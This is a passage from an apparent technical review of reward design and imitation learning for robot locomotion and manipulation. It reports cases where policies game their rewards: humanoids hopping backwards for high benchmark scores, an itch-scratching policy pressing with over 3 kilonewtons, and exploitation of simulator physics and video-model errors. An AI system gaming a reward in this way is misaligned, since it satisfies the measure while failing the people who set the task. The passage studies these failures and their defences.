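Many terms in a walking reward try to describe what natural movement looks like. Peng and colleagues (2021) replaced that description with recordings, in a method called adversarial motion priors. Its discriminator works like GAIL's but sees only pairs of successive states (s, s′), so recordings of people or animals will do even though they contain no motor commands. Training pushes its output D towards 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the policy's motion, and the policy receives a style reward

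r_style = max(0, 1 − ¼(D(s, s′) − 1)²)

in addition to a simple task reward such as following the commanded speed. Motion that the discriminator takes for a recording earns 1, and motion it confidently rejects earns 0. Escontrela and colleagues (2022) used recordings of a German shepherd in this way to train a real quadruped, and argued that the prior can substitute for a complex hand-written reward.

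The engineer still has to balance style against the task and needs recordings that suit the robot's body. The style reward is also learned, so it has the weaknesses of learned rewards, although the discriminator is continually trained on the policy's latest behaviour.

A more direct method gives the robot one movement to copy. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) scores how closely the body's height, positions, rotations and speeds match a reference motion at each moment. The only other terms are a reward for staying up and penalties for abrupt commands and for exceeding joint limits. The style of the movement comes from the reference, so nobody has to write reward terms for it.

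Other penalties stand for limits that the robot should respect, such as a maximum force on its feet. A penalty subtracts λC from the reward, where C is the cost and λ its weight, so the engineer has to decide how much extra speed justifies a harder landing. A constraint asks for something simpler:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here the engineer states the limit d in physical units, and an algorithm can find λ by raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. The limit usually applies to an average, so single attempts can still exceed it. The engineer also has to choose the right quantity to limit.

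Some published rewards penalize a behavior only above a threshold. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) applies no penalty to footfalls of up to 1,100 newtons, and above that the penalty grows with the square of the excess. It treats landing speeds above 1.5 m/s in a similar way. Gentle steps therefore incur no penalty, but a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward could still outweigh the penalty for a hard one. Seo and colleagues built one limit into the policy itself by deriving the range of its commands from how far each joint can move. They found that this reduced the need for tuning, but they advise removing the bound if it keeps the robot from producing enough torque.

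### Eureka: a language model in the designer's place

The cycle of drafting, training and revising is mostly programming, which large language models do well. Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023) hands them the job. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes the procedure and shows a round in which a simulated arm learns to press a button:

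1. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any reward that came with it.
2. It writes eight reward functions as Python code. A typical one is a weighted sum of parts, here for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each reward for a million time steps.
4. A measure of task success scores the eight policies. The best one pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.
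5. Eureka keeps the best reward and tells the language model how each part of it developed during training. The model revises the code, and the next round begins.

Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. Their follow-up, DrEureka (2024), targeted real robots. It adds an instruction to produce stable, smooth motion, then tests how far each physical parameter of the simulator can vary before the policy fails. The language model uses these ranges to decide how widely to vary friction, mass and other parameters during training. The resulting policies were competitive with human-designed ones on real quadruped walking and manipulation, and a quadruped learned to balance and walk on a yoga ball.

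The language model replaces the person who writes the reward, but the search still selects rewards using a human-written measure. If F is that measure and A(R) is the policy trained on reward R, the goal is to find the reward with the highest expected F(A(R)). For the button, F is a success flag supplied with the simulator. For three of the four groups of tasks in the 2026 comparison, the methods that use such a measure used a dense, hand-designed reward that came with the benchmark. Any flaw in that benchmark reward affects every reward the search keeps.

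### What the successors add

Training a policy for every draft reward takes a lot of compute, so CARD (2025) first checks whether a new reward scores stored successes above stored failures, and skips training if it doesn't. Keeping only the best reward from each round can discard good ideas, so REvolve (2025) keeps several separate populations of rewards and combines them, and RF-Agent (2025) searches a tree of earlier versions. LIMEN (2026) has the language model design the policy's inputs as well as its reward.

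A few systems do without the written measure. RDA (2026) uses a vision-language model to divide the instruction into subtasks and rate frames from each policy's video. A system for the racing game Gran Turismo (2025) uses one model to describe pairs of clips and another to choose the better driver. These methods still depend on a person's description of the task and on a model that can recognize whether the task was done.

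*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six methods on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Most searches trained 40 policies. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and RDA on the fourth, but otherwise no method consistently beat the rest. Of 30 design choices tested one by one, only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
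- summarizing the feedback for the language model
- using task success to rank the rewards
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation

The researchers then added five simple choices to RDA. The result and a variant steered by the benchmark took the first two places overall.

Later rounds helped less and less, probably because they mostly adjusted weights, much as a person would. On ten manipulation tasks, the rewards' average distance from the benchmark's own reward rose slightly over five rounds. A search can thus improve the trained policy without recovering the human-written reward.

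### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the researchers also rated 257 video clips of the trained policies, judging whether the task was done and whether the movement looked natural. Their ratings of completion agreed well with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was 0.36 on tasks that assist a patient and 0.26 on humanoid walking and crawling.

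In nine of 67 clips, the humanoid policy earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. The problem was therefore in the benchmark's reward, which is given for posture and forward speed, and not just in the odd policies that reinforcement learning found. In another case, a policy for scratching an itch scored well while pressing on the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

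The study had only two raters, and both had a stake in it because they helped run it, though few people would call hopping backwards walking. Replacing the written measure with a model that judges video would not fix the scratching case, because force is hard to see. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 judged poor policies about as accurately as people did. On high-scoring policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters, so a search guided by such a judge gets a weaker signal as its policies improve.

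### Profiting from faulty physics

The 2013 survey warned that a policy can also earn reward by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. Simulators advance in small time steps (5 milliseconds in Rudin and colleagues' work), so a foot may already overlap the ground when the program detects the contact and pushes the two apart. If some way of shaking the leg turns this push into forward speed, the policy will be rewarded as if the robot were walking. Engineers also simplify the physics to make simulation faster. Rudin and colleagues simulated collisions only for the feet, shanks, knees and body, so any other part of the robot can pass through an obstacle.

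Such tricks, including the sliding walk in DeepMind's catalogue, are well known but poorly measured. They stop working on hardware because real ground does not push the robot as the simulated ground does. At the least, the robot is slower than it was in simulation, and it may fall.

The main defence is to vary the physics during training, so that a trick that needs one exact value fails on many of the simulated robots. Rudin and colleagues varied ground friction between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensors and pushed the robots every ten seconds. They also used a neural network trained to imitate ANYmal's motors, which are hard to model by hand. Penalties on joint acceleration and abrupt commands also help, because they reduce the reward for fast shaking.

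The real ANYmal then climbed stairs and crossed obstacles, but its map of the terrain was less accurate than in simulation, and the team had to limit its speed to 0.6 m/s. Seo and colleagues similarly varied friction, mass and other properties, and their G1 performed a dance of more than two minutes. Both papers show successful runs on hardware but do not report a failure rate or how many policies were rejected first.

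### Profiting from a learned video model

The newest simulators are video world models, which need no hand-written physics. A video world model takes a few camera images and a sequence of robot actions, and generates the images that should follow. It can reproduce a real kitchen or laboratory without anyone building a 3D model of it, which makes it attractive for training vision-language-action models. However, the generated video may be wrong, and a policy can learn from the errors as if they were real.

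Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, found the errors concentrated in near misses. When a gripper closed slightly beside an object, existing models such as Cosmos-Predict 2 often generated a video showing it pick the object up. A reward function applied to that video then rewards a failed grasp. *WoVR* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning on such videos gives the policy an incentive to exploit the model's systematic errors instead of making progress on the task. Long attempts make this worse because the model generates each image from the previous ones, so small errors accumulate, as *HaWMPO* (2026) notes.

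Much of the problem comes from the training data. Robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, so a video model is trained on few examples of a grasp that fails by a centimetre. Liu and colleagues therefore collected both near misses and successes, with about 35,000 recordings across 23 simulated tasks and then roughly 50 of each kind for every new task. They also trained their model to output success or failure along with the images.

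They tested the model on eight tasks, with 50 recordings each, by comparing the outcome it predicted with the real one. The generated video showed the right outcome in 88.5% of cases, and the predicted reward was right in 87.25%. For a real robot pushing a cube, the reward was right in only 78%. These figures count both rewarded failures and unrewarded successes as errors, but a policy can exploit only the rewarded failures. They also measure accuracy on recorded behaviour, whereas training pushes a policy towards whatever behaviour the model wrongly rewards.

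A policy's mistakes change as it learns, so Liu and colleagues ran each improved policy on the real robot, added the new successes and failures to the data, and retrained the video model before the next round. VICE updates its classifier for the same reason. After one round of training inside the model, success on the real robot rose by 23.4 percentage points for placing a cup and 13.3 points for pushing a cube. A second round with the retrained model added another 13.3 points on average. Training in an imperfect video model can therefore improve performance on a real robot, at least on short tasks with a fixed camera. Some or all of the second gain may have come from the policy's additional training rather than from correcting the model.

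## Large demonstration datasets and policies trained without a reward, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, many groups working on manipulation have trained robots without any reward, whether hand-written, learned or computed on generated video. People perform the task, usually by controlling the robot's arms remotely (teleoperation), and the policy learns to reproduce what they did. Kober and Peters had used a demonstration as the starting point for reinforcement learning on the ball-in-a-cup game. On the newer view, enough demonstrations make both reinforcement learning and the reward unnecessary. This is attractive for a task such as folding a shirt, which most people can do but few could write a reward formula for.

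### Copying people who work differently

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Each recording pairs what the robot's cameras and joint sensors measured, o, with the demonstrator's action a, and often with an instruction ℓ. Training adjusts the policy π to do the following:

maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over all recorded steps

This makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. It is ordinary supervised learning, so the robot doesn't have to move during training.

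The method can fail when demonstrators act differently. Suppose half of them steer the gripper 10 cm to the left of a mug and half steer it 10 cm to the right. A network that outputs a single position and minimises the mean squared error will output the middle, where the squared error is always 10² = 100 cm². Either side would give an average of (0 + 20²)/2 = 200 cm². The robot then drives the gripper into the mug, which every demonstrator avoided.

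Chi and colleagues (2023) addressed this with Diffusion Policy, which learns a probability distribution over movements. During training, a program adds random noise to the demonstrated actions, and a network learns to predict that noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in several steps until a movement like the demonstrated ones remains. Depending on the starting noise, the robot moves to the left or right of the mug, but rarely to the middle, because no demonstration went there. Chi and colleagues reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods on benchmark tasks.

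Predicting a whole sequence of actions at once, called action chunking, also helps. A policy that chose a side again at every time step could keep switching between them in front of the mug, while a policy that predicts a sequence stays with one side for the length of the chunk. Longer chunks make movement smoother but reactions slower. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) describes a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence that predicts 50 steps at a time, or one second of movement on most of its robots. The robot executes 15 or 25 of those steps before switching to a new prediction.

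### How small errors add up

A cloned policy learns only from situations that the demonstrators reached. One mistake can put the robot in an unfamiliar situation, where it is likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound on how much these mistakes can hurt performance. Suppose the policy departs from the expert's action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert visits, an attempt lasts T steps, and the penalty for each step is at most 1. Cloning then adds at most T²ε to the expert's expected total penalty, because the policy makes about Tε such mistakes per attempt and each can add a penalty of up to 1 on as many as T steps.

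Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) reduced the effect of these errors with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot runs its own policy, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, and the next round of training uses the old and new data together. The policy also learns to recover from its mistakes this way. If one mistake adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the total added cost is of order uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches.

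With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per attempt. The bound for cloning is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the bound for DAgger is 0.1 if u = 1. Without corrections, the error rate would have to be a hundred times lower to reduce the cloning bound to 0.1. DAgger's advantage depends on mistakes being reversible. When a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping a glass, u can approach T, where the two bounds become the same.

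These are worst cases, and cloning is safer than the bound when the demonstrations happen to include recoveries from mistakes. Predicting actions in chunks also reduces the number of decisions. A robot that executes 25 steps per prediction makes 40 decisions in a 1,000-step task, although each is harder to get right.

Human corrections still improve large models. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) trained XR-2, a policy for two-armed household robots, first on demonstrations and then on recordings of people correcting the robot as it worked. Success rose steadily both with more demonstrations and with more corrections.

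### The growth in data

Google's RT-1 (2022) showed that one network could learn hundreds of tasks from a single large set of demonstrations, which people recorded on 13 robots over 17 months. Open X-Embodiment (2023) pooled recordings from many laboratories and kinds of robot. DROID (2024) emphasized variety instead of size, with recordings from 564 scenes. Physical Intelligence's first general policy, π0 (2024), combined a vision-language model with the company's own teleoperation data.

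Another company, Generalist, has reported much larger figures. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gave the first, and *GEN-1* roughly doubled it five months later. People wearing inexpensive devices recorded the data during everyday activities, so hardly any of it is robot data in the usual sense. The model is first trained on robot data when it learns a specific task, using about an hour of recordings. *Being-H0.5* (2026) describes one of the largest research collections of robot recordings.

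| Dataset or model | Year | Size | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 2022 | 130,000 demonstrations | Peer-reviewed paper |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | About 1 million demonstrations, 22 kinds of robot | Peer-reviewed paper |
| DROID | 2024 | 76,000 demonstrations, 350 hours | Peer-reviewed paper |
| π0 | 2024 | Over 10,000 hours | Company paper, later peer-reviewed |
| GEN-0 | 2025 | 270,000 hours | Company post |
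| *Being-H0.5* | 2026 | About 14,000 hours, 30 kinds of robot | Preprint |
| GEN-1 | 2026 | Over 500,000 hours | Company post |
| XR-2 | 2026 | 1,500 hours, open to all | Preprint |

The totals overlap because the Being-H0.5 collection includes Open X-Embodiment. An hour of data from a wearable device is also less useful for training a robot than an hour of teleoperation if the person's movements don't suit the robot's body, and nobody has published how many hours of wearable data match an hour of teleoperation.

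*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, provides the best-controlled evidence that training one policy on many tasks helps. It extended Diffusion Policy to many tasks and compared the resulting policies with single-task policies in blind, randomised trials. Training on many tasks first made the policies more successful and robust, and they then learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the data that single-task policies needed.

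Companies have reported more striking results, but these are harder to check. π0.7 was the newest model on Physical Intelligence's list of releases in October 2026. According to Ai and colleagues, it makes espresso, folds laundry and builds boxes about as well as separate policies that the company tuned for each task with reinforcement learning. They report that it often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in the training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They add that with so much data, it is hard to know whether a task is really new.

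More varied training data has mainly helped policies work in a wider range of settings. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that earlier work found a power law linking the number of training environments and objects to performance in new ones, but calls it an open question how precision and reliability grow with data. Generalist's scaling curves instead predict the error in guessing the next action, and a policy can have a low error and still ignore the user's request.

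### Where the goal went

A policy trained without a reward function still has a goal, which people now set in other ways. One is the choice of what to record and keep. For *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark, four operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks, and people inspected every recording for completion and quality. Such a filter has a simple mathematical form. If wᵢ is 1 for a recording that passes and 0 for one that doesn't, training solves

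maximise Σᵢ wᵢ log π(recording i)

The weight wᵢ is a sparse success reward that someone applies once, before training. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) point out that the resulting shortage of failures in the data suits cloning but not training a model to recognise failure. Liang and colleagues list selecting training data as one of the tasks that depend on judging whether a robot did its task.

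The instruction defines the rest of the goal, and for π0.7 it includes more than the name of the task. People scored the quality of the training recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the segments that contained mistakes, and a program added the length of each recording. When the robot performs a task, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a duration shorter than that of about 85% of the recordings of that task. The prompt can also include an image of the desired next state.

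A user can also show the goal. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a model succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten simple tasks when given one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and no further training. Ten training steps on five minutes of data raised the average to 83%.

A short demonstration leaves much of the desired behaviour unspecified. Models that Generalist had tuned only to put one block in a bowl sometimes sorted blocks by colour. Another model removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl, as the task required, but sometimes put the paper back afterwards. Generalist presents these behaviours as useful improvisation, but had already warned in its post on GEN-1 that such behaviour is "at times a liability", because success also depends on what the robot should not do.

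### Why imitation might avoid reward hacking

The case for behaviour cloning as a safeguard against reward hacking is that the recordings determine in advance which situations training evaluates. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own behaviour determines them, which is how policies find errors in the reward. A cloned policy could accidentally repeat the brick flip of DeepMind's simulated arm, but training would not make the flip more frequent unless demonstrators had done it too.

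Cloning also needs no simulator, so the policy has no faulty physics to exploit. It keeps the robot near behaviour that people already accept, as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty is meant to do during reinforcement learning. The argument doesn't extend to every kind of imitation. GAIL, for example, rewards its policy with a discriminator's score, which the policy could exploit like any other learned reward.

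The discussion so far concerns reward hacking in the strict sense. A similar problem can arise without a reward, because how well a policy predicts actions is only a proxy for whether it does what people want, and a policy can predict the recorded actions well by relying on the wrong cues.

### Right on the recordings, wrong on the robot

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed that causal confusion, which misled some of Tien and colleagues' reward models, also affects imitation, so giving a policy more information can make imitation worse. Their example is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the dashboard can predict braking from the light and do very well on the recordings. But when the policy is driving, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking. A policy whose input leaves out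 the light has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives better.

*CIVIL* (2025) describes the same problem in manipulation. If a bowl always stands next to the cup in the demonstrations, a robot can find the cup by looking at the bowl. For a linear policy, infinitely many sets of weights then reproduce the demonstrated actions exactly. These weights produce different actions when someone moves the bowl.

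In *CUPID* (2025), a real robot arm had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls tended to occur with a white background. When the background was white and another book lay on top, the policy often pulled horizontally anyway, and the upper book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of attempts. Removing the demonstrations that contributed most to the failures raised the success rate to 84%.

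The comparison with learned rewards partly supports imitation. Reinforcement learning on a reward that relied on the wrong features drove Tien and colleagues' simulated arm to extreme behavior, while the book-pulling robot made a familiar movement at the wrong time. A mistimed movement can still break things, and fixing the problem again required someone to judge which attempts had failed. *GABRIL* (2025) tries to fix it without that judgment by using records of where people looked to keep the policy's attention on what mattered to them.

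### Following the scene instead of the instruction

Large robot policies have a particularly common form of this problem. If each scene in the data nearly always comes with the same task, the policy can tell from the picture what to do and has little to gain from the words. *APT* (2026) puts a limit on the gain. Let H(ℓ | o) be the entropy of the instruction given the image, a measure of how uncertain the instruction remains once the scene is known. Then

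loss without the instruction ≤ loss with the instruction + H(ℓ | o)

where both losses are the lowest achievable. If two instructions are equally common in a scene, the last term is 1 bit. If one of them accounts for 99% of the recordings, it is about 0.08 bits. *APT* argues that training therefore drifts towards the simpler policy that looks only at the picture.

In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, only slightly below the 47.8% for a policy that had them. The second policy's score is therefore weak evidence of whether it used its instructions.

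Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave three published models new but feasible instructions in familiar simulated scenes. The table shows success rates in percent. The last two columns come from the same trials with new instructions.

| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
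| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

When Fang and colleagues removed the object that belonged to the old task, average success on one group of new tasks rose from 20% to 40%. The models could therefore do many of these tasks, although some of the failures could reflect a lack of skill.

In an experiment on a real Franka arm, π0.5 was tuned with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The robot touched the left cup in only 20% of trials when asked for it, and the right cup in 30% when asked for that one. Picking up the middle cup instead is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the instructed action on the wrong object and fails the requested task.

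A model can also respond to the words without understanding them. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested GR00T-N1.6 on layouts that recombined positions and colours from training. The model followed every instruction about position but only 5% of those about colour, where guessing would have given 50%. The word "red" made the arm move down, wherever the red object was.

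Fang and colleagues' remedy compares the action a₀ that a model predicts from the image alone with the action a₁ it predicts from image and instruction, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

With ω = 1.5, this raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered how often it did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Adding demonstrations of the less common instructions also helped. On four real tasks, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no such demonstrations, 8 with one per instruction and 22 with two. With the remedy, the totals were 8, 20 and 30.

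Newer models appear to do better. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish, the opposite of everything in its data, and it succeeded much more reliably than the earlier π0.5 and π0.6. To move food from the microwave back to the fridge, it needed generated images of the goal as well as words. The company was testing its own model. The underlying vision-language model matters as well as the training data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that models trained on the same dataset but built on different vision-language models differed considerably in how often they took the shortcut.

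### Copied mistakes and the demonstrator's limits

Behavior cloning reproduces whatever the recordings contain, including fumbled grasps and detours. Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked their recordings by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on all of them. Adding the poorer recordings could make the policy worse if they had no quality labels, but with labels the policy kept improving because it could learn from poor attempts without treating them as examples to follow.

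The labels bring back something like a reward. Ai and colleagues can strengthen their effect with a weight β between 1.3 and 2.2, which makes the policy choose actions roughly in proportion to

π(a | label) × [π(a | label) / π(a | no label)]^β

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the probability that action a would come with that label. The robot therefore favours movements that the model associates with top marks, even over typical good ones. This pushes the policy towards whatever the people who gave the marks liked, though far more weakly than reinforcement learning, which would keep searching for higher marks.

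Selection of this kind can reach the best of the demonstrated range, but exceeding it requires additional methods. Teleoperated demonstrations are slow, which Generalist attributes to time lags, poor visibility and the operator's inability to feel the forces. A policy can't simply play the same movements faster, because that changes how objects slide and swing. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) cites two methods from 2025 that address this problem, SAIL and DemoSpeedup.

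Generalist says that GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models, and that it can work faster than its demonstrations. It also reports 99% success on several tasks where GEN-0 averaged 64%. Generalist trained GEN-1 partly with reinforcement learning and names this as one reason for the speed, so the figures don't show what imitation can achieve alone.

The clearest comparison with people comes from shirt folding on a large two-armed robot for which π0.7 had no laundry data. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, and ten experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with that robot either, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Matching skilled people's first attempts is a low bar for factory work, but it is impressive without any demonstrations of the task on that robot.

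Even π0.7 was trained on attempts by earlier policies as well as human demonstrations, and Physical Intelligence had trained some of those policies with reinforcement learning. When Ai and colleagues left out all recordings of robots working autonomously, the model did worse on every task in the comparison. Part of its skill therefore came from policies that had learned by maximising a reward.

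## Reinforcement learning on top of imitation, 2024 to 2026

Demonstrations can teach a robot a usable skill, but often not one fast and reliable enough for repeated work. A robot that tries to assemble 200 boxes a day and succeeds 90% of the time leaves 20 for someone to redo. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't always help. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot by imitation to flip an object in a pan. It succeeded in 47% of attempts after 20 demonstrations and in 46% after 200.

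Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) describe an "imitation ceiling" in *RL-100*. A policy that only copies demonstrations inherits its demonstrators' limits, including their slow teleoperated movements. Reinforcement learning can exceed these limits because its reward depends on the result of a movement, not its resemblance to a demonstration.

Since 2024, several groups have trained a policy by imitation first and then improved it with reinforcement learning on the real robot. The policy already succeeds some of the time, so a sparse reward for success can be enough to learn from. Nobody has to write a reward for the intermediate steps, but a person or a program has to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and that judgment defines the robot's goal.

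### HIL-SERL: a success classifier and a person who can take over

In Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL, a success classifier makes the decision. Setting up and training a new task works as follows:

1. A person steers the robot to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These images train the classifier, which is usually more than 95% accurate on test images. If it still mistakes failures for successes, or the reverse, the person can add more examples.
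2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. It earns a reward when the classifier registers success and nothing otherwise, apart from a small penalty for gripper movements in tasks that involve grasping. A person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or into trouble, then hands control back.
4. While the robot practises, the learning algorithm updates the policy. Half of each batch of data comes from demonstrations and corrections, and half from the practice runs.

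The algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. It can therefore reuse demonstrations, corrections and old attempts. It trains a network Q(s, a) to estimate the return after taking action a in state s, and moves each estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action the current policy would take in the next state s′. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high Q. If success pays 1 and γ is 0.99, success 50 steps away is worth about 0.61 and success 100 steps away about 0.37. The robot therefore learns to work quickly even though the reward has no term for speed.

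Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that complete the task, especially early in training, because they make the value estimates too high, which can destabilise learning. Short corrections work better, and the robot needs fewer of them as it improves.

The table shows some of the tasks. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials of each one.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
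|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card into a motherboard | 1.5 hours | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up a USB plug and insert it | 2.5 hours | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Push a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Mount the top panel of a shelf | 1 hour | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
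| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | not reported | not reported |

Across all tasks, imitation averaged 49.7% success and 9.6 seconds per attempt, while HIL-SERL averaged 100% and 5.4 seconds. For most tasks, imitation and HIL-SERL had the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of human corrections, so the difference comes mainly from using this data for reinforcement learning. 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

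Luo and colleagues tested the reward alone, without demonstrations or corrections, on three tasks, and the robot never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it always flipped the object in the pan, but it inserted the memory card only 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard panel.

Policies can learn to fool a classifier that stays fixed during training, but Luo and colleagues do not report this happening. The extra examples of failure and the short training times may have helped, as may the corrections, which keep the robot close to a real solution. Luo and colleagues did not test these explanations.

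Corrections can also make a weak policy look successful during training. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which uses HIL-SERL as a baseline on five other tasks, tests final policies with nobody intervening. Other researchers have extended this kind of training to vision-language-action models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists ConRFT, which combines behaviour cloning with learning a Q-function, and HAPO, which uses interventions to steer the model away from unwanted motions. It criticises both for using reinforcement learning for the whole task, including parts that may not need it.

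### RECAP: turning a person's verdict into a label

Making an espresso or folding a shirt takes minutes, compared with seconds for HIL-SERL's tasks. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) tackled these longer tasks with RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method for improving a vision-language-action model through practice.

With RECAP, a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. This one label determines the reward at every step:

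- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large number
- −1 at every other step

From any moment in a successful attempt, the return is therefore minus the number of steps left. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction. It trains on the returns of all the demonstrations and attempts collected so far. RECAP then calculates the advantage of each action, which measures how much better things went than expected over the next 50 steps, or one second:

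A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(after those steps) − V(now)

Suppose three attempts start from the same scene and the failure penalty C is 1,000. One succeeds after 300 steps, one after 500, and one fails after 600. Their returns are −300, −500 and −1,600, so the value function learns to predict the average, −800, for the starting scene. Fifty steps later the three scenes look different, and the value function can predict a separate return for each.

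| Attempt | V after 50 steps | Advantage of the first action | Label with a cutoff of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds after 300 steps | −250 | −50 − 250 + 800 = 500 | Positive |
| Succeeds after 500 steps | −450 | −50 − 450 + 800 = 300 | Negative |
| Fails after 600 steps | −1,550 | −50 − 1,550 + 800 = −800 | Negative |

With a cutoff of 0, the slower success would also get a positive label, so a higher cutoff puts more weight on speed. Amin and colleagues usually set the cutoff so that about 40% of the data from new attempts was positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10% was positive. They also gave every human correction a positive label, whatever its advantage, assuming that experts correct the robot well.

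RECAP labels each moment of an attempt separately, so a good grasp can be labeled positive even if the attempt later fails. The policy then trains on all the data by supervised learning, with the label as an additional text input. During deployment, the label is always set to positive advantage, so the policy produces the kind of movement that went better than expected in the data.

Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successes per hour. A robot that takes three minutes per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time has 16 successes per hour, while one that takes two minutes and succeeds 90% of the time has 27. On espresso making and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a model tuned only on demonstrations of the task. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

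Two rounds of 300 attempts, without any corrections, raised throughput by 50% for folding T-shirts and shorts. Box assembly took two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Its throughput fell after the first round but ended at twice its starting level. In longer runs, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption.

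Another experiment shows that the success label directly controls the robot's behaviour. Amin and colleagues counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up, and laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier policy fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot met the stricter standard 97% of the time.

### Rewards from predicted steps to the goal

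Labelling every attempt limits how many robots one person can train. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) used the robot's own model both to compute the reward and to decide whether an attempt had succeeded. While learning to imitate, the model also learns to predict how many steps remain until the goal. At step 60 of a demonstration that ends at step 100, the correct prediction is 40.

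During practice, a frozen copy of the model makes this prediction, d, before and after each action. The reward is the difference:

r = d(before) − d(after)

If the prediction falls from 40 to 37, the robot earns 3. If it then drops the object and the prediction jumps to 70, it loses 33. When the prediction becomes very small, the attempt ends and counts as a success. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this more reliable than training the model to classify success directly.

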